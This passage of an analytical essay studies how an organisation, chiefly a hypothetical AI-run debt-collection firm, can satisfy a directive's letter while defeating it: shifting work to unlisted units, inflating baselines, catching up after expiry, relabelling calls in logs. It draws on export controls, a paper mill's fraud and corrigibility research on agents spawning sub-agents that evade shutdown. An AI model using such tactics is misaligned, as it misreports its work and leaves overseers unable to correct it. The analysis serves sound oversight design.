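BIS put the Chinese cloud-computing group Inspur on the list on 2 March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until two years later. It held that they had contributed to Inspur's supercomputers for military use, particularly by "acquiring or attempting to acquire" items of US origin (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Until they were listed, according to the law firm Fredrikson's account of BIS's reasoning, the subsidiaries were free to acquire technology that Inspur could not acquire directly.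 These facts are not enough to calculate a leakage ratio, which also requires knowing what the subsidiaries would have bought if Inspur had never been listed.

Throttled work can also move between two units that a directive does list, if the directive treats them differently. In December 2024, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), complained to the Commerce Secretary about rules that differed between Chinese chip plants. He cited a report that the chipmaker SMIC had connected two of its facilities, one under strict licensing and one under looser rules, by a "wafer bridge". Moolenaar wrote that SMIC could easily move sensitive technology across it, which does not mean that SMIC had done so.

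The precedent is imperfect in one respect, because the order binds exporters while their customers gain from a gap in the list. The debt-collection firm both receives the order and profits from the gap, so it has the motive and the means to exploit it.

### The 50% ownership rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was published in the Federal Register the next day. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which one or more of them held at least 50%, directly or indirectly. It also covered companies owned by listed military end users and by certain parties under financial sanctions.

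In a worked example from BIS, listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers C, and the stricter of the two owners' licence conditions applies to it. If C owns 50% of company D, the rule covers D as well. Economic interest can shrink quickly along such a chain, and here A and B together have an interest of only 25% in D.

The case for the rule is much like the case against defining a directive's scope by listing units by name. BIS worried that listed companies could set up new foreign companies to evade the restrictions and deceive exporters into supplying them. It had kept publishing rules to add affiliates, but another company could appear after each addition. A rule based on ownership covers a new subsidiary from the day it exists. BIS also pointed out that the Treasury had long used a 50% test for sanctions, so many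 exporters already knew how to apply one. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS described the change as closing "a significant loophole".

Industry groups mostly accepted that evasion was a problem but objected to the remedy. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) counted more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on the military list and more than 13,000 on the relevant sanctions lists. It estimated that the rule would add thousands of companies, "possibly tens of thousands", many of them in unrelated and non-sensitive business. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) also complained of a disproportionate effect on non-sensitive trade. Both groups represent companies that lose sales under the rule, and the figure of tens of thousands is a guess. BIS later estimated that a year without the rule would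 save only 245 licence applications. That is compatible with the association's estimate, because an exporter who gives up on a customer never applies for a licence.

Nexperia shows how far the ownership rule could reach. Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) recounts that the Chinese-listed company Wingtech bought the European chipmaker in 2019 and that BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia automatically. Wingtech plainly did not buy Nexperia to evade a listing that came five years later. The risk that Nexperia would pass technology to its parent may still have been real, but a 50% ownership test treats an established manufacturer the same as a newly registered shell company.

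The debt-collection firm's owners would have the same problem if they extended their throttle to every unit the firm controls. Unit C would have to drop from 2,000 calls a day to 1,000, even if no debtor had complained about it and it had taken on no extra accounts. The firm could no longer shift throttled calls to its other units, but it would also lose 1,000 calls a day that the owners never meant to suppress.

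Checking compliance becomes harder too. With a list of names, an exporter can simply look up the customer. BIS acknowledged that under the new rule the government's screening list would no longer be exhaustive, and that exporters would have to find out who owned their customers and would be liable even for innocent mistakes. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that screening companies work from different ownership data and would reach different conclusions about the same customer. In its *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (August 2026), the Business Software Alliance added that ownership structures keep changing, so an answer can go out of date, and that hasty implementation would produce false positives. CTA, a technology trade group, called the rule as drafted "unworkable". A typed directive with a similar scope would lose some of the certainty that makes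 fixed fields attractive, because checking it would depend on facts outside the directive and the call log.

The ownership test also leaves gaps. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that a subsidiary can escape the rule if its owner cuts its stake to 49%. BIS partly addressed this with a separate prohibition, which applies whenever an exporter knows that a company is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one. It also treated a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further enquiry. But according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, a company that listed parties control through board seats, without owning half of it, is not automatically covered. An independent contractor would be outside the rule for the same reason.

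The industry also objected that the rule did not cover foreign competitors, which the Semiconductor Industry Association expected to sell the restricted customers whatever US companies could not. Those sales would defeat the rule's purpose, though the US exporters would have done nothing to cause them. The situation is like that of the rival agency that takes over a throttled firm's accounts, and no wording of the customer list would prevent it. USCBC, the US-China Business Council, argued that the Treasury's test "does not translate cleanly" to export licensing, partly because the Treasury has a single consolidated list and government-generated ownership intelligence.

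### What became of the ownership rule

The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, after which it would return automatically the next day. On 9 November 2026, however, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which continued the suspension through 10 January 2027.

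Neither decision settled the argument about cost and overreach. BIS stated in both notices that it had not considered the public comments on the rule. The National Law Review article attributes the timing to trade diplomacy. The United States reportedly agreed to the original pause in exchange for China suspending its controls on rare earth minerals, and the extension matched a two-month extension of the two countries' trade truce. The suspension is therefore not evidence that the rule failed. The rule was also in effect for only six weeks, with temporary exemptions for some transactions, which was too short to show whether it reduced evasion. For the design of a scope field, the problem is well documented, but the remedy, though plausible, has had very little testing.

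### Carbon leakage

Climate economists measure the same effect with the carbon leakage rate. When one country limits or taxes greenhouse gas emissions, some production may move to countries with weaker rules. The rate is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall in the country that acted. A rate of 0.2 means that higher emissions abroad offset a fifth of the domestic cut. The formula is the leakage ratio, with countries in place of units and tonnes of carbon dioxide in place of phone calls.

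Emissions can move abroad through fuel prices as well as through factories that relocate. If a large group of countries burns less oil or coal, the world price falls and other countries buy more. No company has to plan this or even know about it, so it is more like the load balancer than a decision to send accounts to unit C. Both effects are hard to measure because economists have to estimate what emissions abroad would have been without the policy.

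The climate case supports the general point that a restriction with a boundary can push activity across it, in amounts ranging from nothing to more than the whole cut. But a rate for steel or cement should not serve as a forecast for an AI-run firm, where a database account can change hands in seconds. Moving steel production is expensive because a steelworks takes years to build and the steel then has to be transported.

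### Agents that create other agents

AI safety researchers met a version of the scope problem when they considered how to switch an agent off. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) asks what it would take for an agent to accept correction, and *Human Control* (2023) restates its conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it modifies itself or builds new parts, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

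The condition on new agents is needed because an agent can obey its shutdown button perfectly and still defeat the purpose of shutdown. Shutdown ends the agent's own work on its goal, but a sub-agent that ignores the button could continue that work. The agent has a motive to create one, since doing so serves its goal, and a rule to stop when someone presses the button doesn't forbid it. A designer who has secured obedience therefore still needs to ensure that the agent preserves the order's effect. A firm that throttles unit A and moves its accounts to a new unit D is likewise obeying an order while undoing its effect.

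The argument identifies a requirement but doesn't show how to build it in. One early proposal, utility indifference, adjusts what the agent values so that it has nothing to gain from preventing its own shutdown. *Human Control* reports that Soares and colleagues found this insufficient, because an indifferent agent may have no incentive to avoid creating incorrigible sub-agents. The agent neither gains nor loses if a sub-agent ignores the shutdown button, so it might create one that does simply because that sub-agent is useful.

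Learning what people want does not automatically solve the problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent that tries to learn a human's values and act on them can fail every condition the paper takes from Soares and colleagues, including the one about sub-agents, when its representation of those values may be imperfect. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by contrast, presents a design that gives the agent an incentive to avoid building sub-agents that nobody can shut down, and to pass its shutdown behaviour on to its successors. The result depends on three formal conditions, suitable physical safeguards and an environment that does not actively work against the agent's incentives. It therefore shows a possible solution in a model, and deployed agents cannot be assumed to have the same property.

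A later paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), focuses more narrowly on agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests in given circumstances. It treats the repair and preservation of safety measures as out of scope. An agent could meet this narrower standard and still leave sub-agents running after it stops.

Even a complete solution would cover only part of what can go wrong with a scope. The condition applies to agents that the recipient creates, which include unit D and new sub-agents. It does not apply to sending accounts to unit C or the contractor, because both already existed.

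A unit may be willing to obey an order it never receives. Suppose unit D would throttle itself at once if the owners told it to. It is corrigible in the ordinary sense, and unit A broke no condition by creating it. But the directive names only A and B, so unit D has received no order and goes on making 5,000 calls a day. To prevent this, an order to unit A would also have to bind whatever unit A creates or hands its work to. This is fairly simple for a shutdown, since every descendant stops. A throttle order would also have to specify whether A and D may make 3,000 calls each or must share 3,000 between them, because only a shared limit preserves the cut at unit A.

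## Duration: acting before the start and catching up after expiry

The throttle on the debt-collection firm runs from 2 November to 1 December. Even if the owners close every gap in the scope, so that the firm cannot move calls to unit C, unit D or a contractor, it can still move them to before 2 November or after 1 December. The nightly check covers 30 days of the call log, and the firm's agents know the dates from the duration field.

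### Clearing the backlog

Units A and B together make 5,000 fewer calls a day than usual, so by the evening of 1 December the directive has suppressed 150,000 calls. Most of the debts are still unpaid, and the firm has kept the list. On 2 December, it starts making 15,000 extra calls a day, and after ten days it has made all 150,000.

| Calls received by debtors | Without the directive | Faithful execution | Catching up |
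|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November to 1 December (30 days) | 360,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 to 11 December (10 days) | 120,000 | 120,000 | 270,000 |
| Total | 480,000 | 330,000 | 480,000 |
| Rebound ratio | n/a | 0 | 1 |
| Comparisons passed | n/a | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The rebound ratio is the extra activity that the directive causes after it expires, divided by the activity it suppressed while it ran. Here it is 150,000 ÷ 150,000, or 1. Over the 40 days, debtors get as many calls as they would have without the order. In the last ten days, they get 27,000 a day, more than twice the volume they complained about.

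The firm has not breached any field of the directive. Units A and B, the two named in the scope, stayed at or below half their baseline on each of the 30 days, as the type required. The duration ended on 1 December, and the directive does not cover 2 December.

A slower catch-up is harder to notice. At 3,000 extra calls a day, the firm needs 50 days to clear the same backlog. The rebound ratio is still 1, but owners who compare December with October see a rise of only a quarter, which they might attribute to Christmas spending. The firm can also combine catching up with moving calls between units. If unit C takes on 3,000 of the suppressed calls each day, 90,000 calls leak during the order and 60,000 remain for later. The leakage ratio of 0.6 and the rebound ratio of 0.4 add up to 1, so debtors again gain nothing overall.

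The rebound ratio should be 1 only if the whole backlog is still worth doing. A courier that stops delivering for a month still has every parcel to deliver, but a debt collector that has missed four reminder calls to the same person may need to make only one, or none if that person has since paid. The ratio should therefore be lower for work that loses its value over time, or when one later action can replace several missed ones.

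Activity can surge after a halt expires without anyone planning a catch-up. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, lets an operator suspend a scheduled job. Runs that fall within the suspension count as missed, and when the operator lifts the suspension, Kubernetes schedules them immediately unless the job has a starting deadline. A firm that halted a unit this way could get a burst of activity at expiry because of a default setting, much as the old load balancer could send calls to unit C.

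### When resuming is legitimate

Returning to 12,000 calls a day on 2 December is different from making 27,000. Whether either is acceptable depends on why the owners sent the order.

| The owners' purpose, and the position on 2 December | 12,000 calls a day | 27,000 calls a day for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| To gain time for a review, which has cleared the firm's calling practices | What they wanted | Doubtful, since the review looked at ordinary volumes |
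| To spare debtors until the firm repairs a dialler that rings people at night, and the fault remains | Defeats the purpose | Defeats it further |
| To free phone lines during a busy November | What they wanted | Harmless if the lines now have room |

If the owners wanted time for a review, they probably expected to return to the old rate. If they wanted to spare debtors until someone fixed the dialler, returning to that rate exposes debtors to the same fault. The firm isn't necessarily to blame for this, because a firm that carried out the order faithfully would also have gone back to 12,000 calls on 2 December. The purpose fails in that case because the owners chose an end date that was too early. The firm is responsible if the repair was its job and its agents put it off until the order expired.

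The backlog calls are easier to judge. The firm would not have made them under faithful execution, so if they defeat the purpose, its response to the directive is the cause. An organization that is unsure could ask the owners before it resumes, but none of the fields requires it to.

### Acting before the start

Suppose the owners send the directive on 23 October to give the firm time to prepare. The firm then knows about the limit for ten days before it takes effect. At 15,000 extra calls a day, it can make 150,000 extra calls before 2 November, then halve its calls on schedule and have no backlog to clear. The rebound ratio is zero because it includes only activity after expiry. To detect the shift, the owners would have to start their comparison on the day the firm learned of the order.

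An order that takes effect on receipt, as an OpenC2 command does when it contains no times, leaves no such gap. Agents that see complaints pile up might still guess that an order is coming. Some work, such as chasing overdue payments, also can't be done early.

The days before the start may also determine how strict the limit is. The example directive doesn't specify the baseline days. Suppose the check uses the average of the ten days before the start. If A and B double their calls on those days, A's baseline becomes 12,000 and B's becomes 8,000. Half of each baseline is 6,000 calls for A and 4,000 for B, which is what they ordinarily make. The firm can then carry on as usual for 30 days and pass all 60 comparisons. Debtors get no relief during the order, and they receive 100,000 extra calls before it starts.

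How much a firm gains from this depends on how much of the measuring period it can influence. Let *n* be the number of days in the baseline period, *m* the number of those days on which the firm already knows about the order, and *x* the proportion by which it raises its calls on them. The ceiling, as a share of ordinary volume, is then

0.5 × (1 + *x* × *m* / *n*).

When the firm doubles its calls, *x* is 1. With a ten-day period entirely within the notice, the ceiling is 100% of ordinary volume. With a 60-day period of which the firm can influence only the last ten days, the ceiling is about 58%, or 3,500 calls a day for unit A instead of 3,000. If the period ends before 23 October, *m* is zero and the firm gains nothing.

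### Electricity demand response and the OpenADR format

Electricity companies have long used timed orders to reduce consumption. In event-based demand response, customers agree in advance to use less electricity for a defined period when the utility calls on them. *Transforming Demand Response using OpenADR 3.0* (Nordman, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports that utilities call such events only occasionally, perhaps a dozen times a year, and usually judge the result by comparing event days with normal or "baseline" days. It also reports that prices that vary through the day and companies that manage many customers' devices together are displacing this method.

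OpenADR (Open Automated Demand Response) is a standard format for these requests. The utility sends events to the customer's equipment, which sends reports back. Events and reports both consist of time intervals, and every event belongs to a programme the utility has defined. Version 3, released in 2023, uses JSON, as does the example directive.

A sample event in OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 2.0 DR Program Guide* is close to a typed directive. It specifies a thermostat shift of six degrees Fahrenheit for two resources, `resource_1` and `resource_2`, for four hours from 13:00. It gives 24 hours' notice and allows the equipment to begin as much as ten minutes late. The temperature shift corresponds to the type, the two resources to the scope, and the start time and length to the duration. The guide's event templates also have entries for "Ramp Up" and "Recovery", so the designers had considered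 the start and end of the window, although one thermostat scenario sets both entries to "None".

Demand response is a better guide to the duration field than a firewall is, because the recipients of an event have their own standing goals and the event doesn't include the reason the grid needs relief. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm before, during and after the event.

### Rebound in Danish homes

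Müller and Jansen (2018), in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, measured what happens when such a limit ends. They ran more than 70 experiments across 322 inhabited houses with electric heat pumps on the Danish island of Bornholm. A signal could switch a pump off and keep it off. Once they released the signal, the thermostat controlled the pump again.

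In a typical experiment, they throttled 141 of the houses at 22:00 and released them an hour later. The other houses served as a reference group. The researchers scaled the reference group's consumption to match that of the throttled houses over the previous eight hours, then used it to estimate what the throttled houses would have consumed without the signal. Consumption fell by an average of 159 kW during the hour. After the release, most of the pumps came back on together, and consumption peaked at 128 kW above the estimate.

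These two figures cannot be combined into a rebound ratio because one is an average over an hour and the other is a momentary peak. The ratio requires the total extra energy, which Müller and Jansen left to future work. They found the rebound harder to predict than the reduction, with a median error of 23% for the rebound's peak and 7% for the reduction.

Their model of a single pump shows what a rebound needs. The expected extra power just after release is

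*T* × *r* × (1 − *d*) × *p*.

*T* is the length of the throttle in hours, and *r* is the share of its normal heat reserve that the house loses each hour. Their product is the probability that the house has cooled enough for the pump to start at once. *d* is the share of time the pump would have run anyway, and *p* is its rated power. A rebound therefore requires both an unmet need for heat and spare capacity to meet it. It is small in mild weather, because the house hardly cools during the throttle, and in severe cold, because the pump would have been running almost constantly and has little spare capacity.

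The same two factors probably matter for the debt-collection firm. It could not make 27,000 calls a day with phone lines for only 13,000, however long its backlog. But if an AI-run firm can rent more lines and copy agents for ten days, it has more capacity to catch up than a heat pump does in January.

Müller and Jansen reduced the peak by changing only how the order ended. In one experiment, they released the pumps in 74 houses all at once, and the peak was 65 kW. In a second experiment with the same houses, they spread the releases over up to 45 minutes, and the peak was less than 33 kW. *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) reports a similar result in simulation. When the heaters' temperature settings returned to normal immediately, the rebound was about as large as the cut and lasted about an hour. A mitigation method that delayed the return eliminated the rebound.

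### AI computing under timed power limits

Two recent trials applied such limits to clusters of AI chips. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Phoenix, Arizona, on 256 graphics processors. The local utilities required the cluster to keep its power use 25% below average for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. They also prohibited "snap back", so consumption had to stay below its earlier baseline when the event ended. The control software met the requirements on both test days, mainly by slowing or pausing jobs whose users could tolerate delay.

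The utilities' order also covered the period after it ended. Their rule limits how high a rebound can go, and if a recipient ordinarily runs at its baseline, the rule would also limit the rebound's total. If the debt-collection firm could make no more than 12,000 calls a day after expiry, its ordinary work would use up the allowance, leaving none for catching up. The owners would need to decide how long this second limit lasted, since the firm could wait for it to end and catch up then.

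In the other trial, described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), Williams, Colangelo and colleagues ran a 96-processor cluster in London for five days while grid organizations sent it signals for 22 events, some without warning. Each signal gave a power target, a start time, a duration and the required ramps. The cluster met all of the more than 200 targets in these events. For cuts of up to ten hours, the controller delayed flexible jobs to off-peak periods. In a separate American test, the researchers moved 10% of an AI model's live requests from Virginia to Illinois while Virginia's grid was under strain.

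A debt-collection firm that delayed its calls or moved them elsewhere in the same way would be catching up after expiry or moving work outside the scope. For the grid, both are a success, because the operator wants less load at a particular place and hour and doesn't mind if the work happens later or elsewhere. The trials show that software can precisely follow timed limits when postponing work serves their purpose, but not what an organization would do if postponing it defeated that purpose. Staff of Emerald AI, which developed the control software, wrote much of both papers.

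The Danish rebound is also a poor model of evasion because it happened when the houses had cooled down and the thermostats responded as they always do. *Quantification of Residential Flexibility Potential using Global Forecasting Models* (2023) likewise attributes differences in how quickly a rebound fades to the type of heating equipment. No pump put off work in anticipation of the limit's end. The field data support the claim that a timed limit on a recipient with an unmet need tends to produce a surge, but they give little indication of how large the surge would be if the recipient could plan for it.

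### A paper mill that inflated its baseline

Baseline inflation, by contrast, takes planning. One well-documented case involves the Rumford Paper Company, which ran a large mill in Maine. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, settled an investigation of the company in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

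The mill usually used about 95 megawatts (MW) and generated nearly all of it on site. In July 2007, it joined a programme that paid large customers to reduce what they drew from the New England grid at peak times. The grid operator set each customer's initial baseline by measuring its consumption over five days. On the advice of an energy consultant, Rumford ran its generator 30 to 40 MW below its usual output during those days and bought the missing power from the grid, which it expected to cost an extra $120,000. Its baseline was therefore far higher than its normal draw from the grid.

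Rumford then turned its generator back up and ran the mill as it always had. Its ordinary consumption from the grid was now far below its baseline, and the difference counted as a reduction. It also understood that the baseline would stay the same as long as the operator accepted its offers every day. Until early February 2008, Rumford offered a reduction every working day, virtually always at the minimum price, and the operator almost always accepted. FERC's enforcement staff calculated that electricity customers had paid about $3.3 million, $2.8 million of it to Rumford, for reductions that never took place.

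Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty and to give up the $2.8 million, but FERC accepted about $3 million to cover both because Rumford was bankrupt. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. In 2012, FERC similarly accused Lincoln, another participant in the programme, of curtailing its generation to create a misleading baseline and then freezing that baseline to collect payments for "phantom load reductions".

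The meter readings at Rumford were apparently accurate, since the mill did draw the extra power on those five days. An automatic check that compared later readings with the baseline would have passed the mill every time. But the programme's rules also required a reduction in consumption, so the mill had to do more than meet a percentage. The example directive has no such rule, and a firm that doubled its calls in late October could point out that every figure in its log was true.

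The mill's incentive also differed from the firm's. Rumford volunteered for a programme that paid for reductions, and it gained by claiming reductions it had not made. The debt-collection firm receives an order it did not ask for and would gain by avoiding a real cut. Both benefit from a high baseline, and both control the activity from which someone else will calculate it.

### End dates, renewals and end conditions

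A principal can set a directive to end on a fixed date, lapse unless renewed, or end when a condition is met. Each choice carries a different risk.

| How the directive ends | In the example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | It ends after 1 December | Silent expiry while the reason for the order persists |
| Renewable term | It ends after 1 December unless the owners renew it for another 30 days | The owners neglect to renew it |
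| End condition | It ends when the review closes | It never ends, or the organization itself decides that it has |

With a fixed end date, both sides know when an order stops applying, and a forgotten order cannot do lasting damage. Müller and Jansen sent every throttle command with a release time, which a device in the house stored so that a lost connection would not leave a family without heating. But the order expires even if the reason for it remains. If the owners' review overruns by a week, debtors lose their protection on 2 December without anyone deciding that they should. Because the end date is known, the firm can also work out how long it must hold its backlog and when to book extra phone lines.

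A renewable term makes the owners review the order every 30 days. If they renew it, the firm cannot be sure when it can clear its backlog, which may make old accounts less worth keeping. But if the person who handles renewals is on leave on 1 December, the order lapses as silently as it would with a fixed date. Each renewal also adds to the backlog. After three terms, the directive has suppressed 450,000 calls, so a catch-up after a missed renewal would be larger.

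An end condition can match the purpose most closely. An order that runs "until the dialler no longer rings people at night" would protect debtors for as long as they needed it. But the condition may never be met. If the owners drop the review without formally closing it, an order that runs until the review closes stays in force indefinitely. An order with no stated end can also run indefinitely. In an OpenADR 3 software library documented on Docs.rs, an interval with no duration lasts for ever. *Intro to OpenADR 3* (Bienert, Sandoval and Nordman, 2025) uses a simplified sample event for teaching that has a start but no duration.

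A time limit helps only if the directive specifies how the limit and the condition combine. A directive that ends when the time runs out or the condition is met, whichever comes first, can still expire too early, as can the Pause instruction in the five-plane architecture, while one that ends only after both have happened can still run forever.

Someone also has to decide whether the condition holds. If the firm's agents certify that they have repaired the dialler, the organization with the strongest interest in lifting the limit controls when it ends. The firm could meet a measurable condition, such as "until complaints fall below 20 a week", by making complaints harder to submit. Even if the count is accurate, halving the calls will probably reduce complaints, so the limit could end before the dialler is repaired, and the complaints would return with the calls.

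## Type: redirecting in name while the old goal continues

Even with a complete list of units and well-chosen dates, what an order requires depends on what its type means. The throttle on the debt-collection firm came with a percentage, which a program could test. Halt, redirect and reverse often come without a number, and the firm may be able to satisfy them with a smaller change than its owners intended. A closed list of actions like OpenC2's limits the words a sender can use, but someone still has to define what each word requires.

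### The least change that satisfies each type

| Type | Least change that satisfies the word | What the owners probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Unit A stops calling but keeps its queue, phone lines and campaign plan ready | The campaign stops, including work to advance it |
| Throttle | Unit A makes half as many calls and keeps the ones that press debtors hardest | Debtors feel about half the pressure |
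| Redirect | Unit B gives its calls a new name | Unit B's capacity goes to the new aim |
| Reverse | The firm deletes a mistaken default notice from its own records | The debtor is as well off as before the notice |

Suppose the firm has wrongly reported 300 debtors to a credit agency as in default, and the owners order it to reverse this. The firm can restore its database from a backup in a minute, and its records then match their earlier state exactly. But the credit agency still has the 300 reports, and a bank may already have refused one of the debtors a mortgage. The firm could ask the agency to correct its files, but however willing it is, it can't undo the bank's refusal.

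A halt does not specify how much of the surrounding work must stop. While unit A makes no calls, other agents could rank its debtors, rewrite its scripts and book extra lines for the restart. This preparation is sensible if the owners stopped the calls to repair a dialler, but it defeats the purpose of the halt if they had doubts about the campaign itself.

Tests of reasoning models show a small-scale version of this. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, with a marker between the two. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted the marker early to force models to stop reasoning and answer. The models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found that this depends heavily on the model. At early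 stopping points, the rate of continued reasoning was nearly 50% for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for gpt-oss-20b. Neither result shows evasion, since the marker appeared in an unusual place and nobody had told the models why they should stop.

A throttle lets the recipient decide what to give up. When Wu and colleagues told models to answer faster, most produced shorter output. But on harder problems, some abandoned their reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer, which accounted for more than 90% of the new errors. They saved time by cutting work that the user needed. Similarly, a firm that has to halve its calls can choose which ones to drop, and might drop those in which debtors arrange affordable payment plans.

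### Record checks that end in a request for payment

A redirect, which has to describe a new aim, leaves the most room for this kind of failure. Suppose many of the complaints concern wrong balances. Instead of the throttle, the owners order unit B to stop making payment calls for 30 days and check account records:

```json
{
  "type": "redirect",
  "to": "record_check",
  "scope": ["unit_B"],
  "duration": {"start": "2026-11-02", "days": 30}
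}
```

The automatic check now tests whether every task in unit B's rows of the log has the label `record_check`. On 2 November, B's agents ring 4,000 debtors, as on any other day. They confirm the address and balance on file and then ask for payment. They log each call as a record check, so the firm passes. The agents have only read the balances out, so the wrong ones remain uncorrected.

Relabelling the calls may not satisfy the directive. If the format defines a record check as comparing the firm's balance with the lender's documents, the calls do not qualify, and the firm has disobeyed the order and put false labels in its log. If the format leaves the term undefined, the agents can point out that they did check a record in every call. Relabelling therefore counts as literal compliance only if the definition is loose enough to include the old work.

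Unit B can relabel its calls without learning new skills or losing revenue. The relabelling is also fairly easy to expose, because an auditor who listened to a few dozen of the calls would hear a request for payment at the end of each.

### Genuine tasks that serve the old goal

Suppose the owners define a record check properly and forbid unit B from phoning debtors. B compares 4,000 balances a day with the lenders' documents, or 120,000 over the 30 days. The firm holds 400,000 accounts, so somebody has to decide which ones to check.

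The firm's revenue goal favours accounts on which the debtor may owe more than the records show. Suppose 5% of balances are too high and 5% too low. If B picked accounts at random, it would find about 6,000 errors of each kind. If it concentrated on accounts that looked undercharged, it might find 12,000 balances that were too low and only 500 that were too high. Every check would be genuine and every correction accurate. But B would help few of the people who complained of overcharging, and 12,000 others would learn that they owed more.

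As under the throttle, the firm has chosen the most profitable plan still open to it. An auditor could inspect any number of individual checks and find no fault, because the problem is which accounts B chose. As with the load balancer, nobody has to plan this result, since software that already sorts every queue by expected revenue will sort the record checks the same way.

### One unit changes its work but the firm does not

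A redirect with a narrow scope changes only part of an organization. Even if unit B faithfully switches to record checks, units A and C still make 8,000 payment calls a day, which the order allows. A broader scope doesn't help much if the order doesn't say how much work to redirect. If the owners redirected the whole firm, it could assign a few agents to record checks and report that it had begun the new work.

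The firm can also restore the capacity for payment calls that the redirect removed. Suppose its records office already makes 4,000 record checks a day, and a check takes the same capacity as a call. Once unit B takes over the checks, the records office is idle, so the firm assigns it to payment calls.

| Tasks a day | Before | Faithful execution | Relabelled calls | Swap with the records office |
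|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment calls by A and C | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Payment calls by B | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Payment calls by the records office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Total payment calls | 12,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Genuine record checks | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| B's tasks labelled as record checks | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

After the swap, unit B does only genuine record checks, and an auditor who spent a month there would find no fault. But the firm as a whole makes as many payment calls as it did before the swap and checks no more records than it did then.

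Economists call this fungibility. A resource is fungible if earmarking it for one use frees another resource for the original use. The leakage of throttled calls to unit C requires spare capacity outside the scope, whereas in the swap, the redirect creates the spare capacity by relieving the records office of its work.

If a redirect moves *r* tasks a day to a new aim, and the organization already does *w* tasks a day for that aim elsewhere, the firm can return at most the smaller of *r* and *w* to the old goal in this way. If the records office had made only 1,000 checks a day, the firm could have recovered only 1,000 calls. An order to do something new is therefore harder to offset than an order to do more of something the organization already does.

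### What foreign aid shows about earmarked resources

Governments that receive foreign aid can do the same. When a donor pays for schools, the government can move some of its own school budget to something else. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1998), in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, explain that if a government would have carried out a project anyway, aid for that project really finances some other spending. Their results for Sub-Saharan Africa suggest that aid there may be partly fungible.

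Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), estimated how much of this happens in different sectors, using annual data from 1971 to 1990 for a main sample of 14 developing countries. For each sector, they estimated how much public spending in that sector rose with each extra dollar of concessionary loans to it (loans on easier terms than the market offers). They controlled for loans to other sectors, the rest of the government's spending, and conditions such as income per head and infant mortality.

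In their model, *φ* is the share of an earmarked loan that the government can treat as ordinary revenue. *β* is the share of any extra dollar of ordinary revenue that it would spend on the sector. An extra dollar of earmarked loans then raises spending in the sector by

1 − *φ* + *φβ*.

A *φ* of 0 means the sector gains the full dollar, and a *φ* of 1 means it gains only *β*, as if the donor had attached no conditions. For transport and communication, *β* was 0.10 and spending rose by $0.92 per dollar of loans, which gives a *φ* of about 0.09.

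| Sector | Extra spending in the sector per $1 of loans | Estimate of *φ* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | $0.92 | 0.09 | Spent as the donors intended |
| Energy | $0.36 | 0.65 | Mostly fungible |
| Agriculture | −$0.05 | 1.08 | Fully fungible |
| Education | $1.55 | −0.60 | Too imprecise to tell |
| Health | −$0.31 | 1.33 | Too imprecise to tell |

*φ* should lie between 0 and 1, but statistical error can push estimates outside that range. The paper's abstract also lists education loans as fungible, but that finding comes only from a second method, which estimated all the sectors jointly, and only when it used public investment data. With government spending data, the same method gave a *φ* of −2.99 for education, so the education result is weak.

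Feyzioglu and colleagues were unsure why transport loans reached their target. They suggested that donors often required governments to match their funding, and that transport projects are so large and indivisible that a government can't easily cut its own share. They found no evidence that governments diverted aid to their armed forces, a common worry among donors.

The estimates for total spending depended heavily on the sample of countries. In the 14-country sample, an extra dollar of aid raised total government spending by $0.95. In a 38-country sample, it raised spending by only $0.33, and the researchers concluded that the rest went into tax relief. The sector results cover only loans, because comparable figures for grants did not exist.

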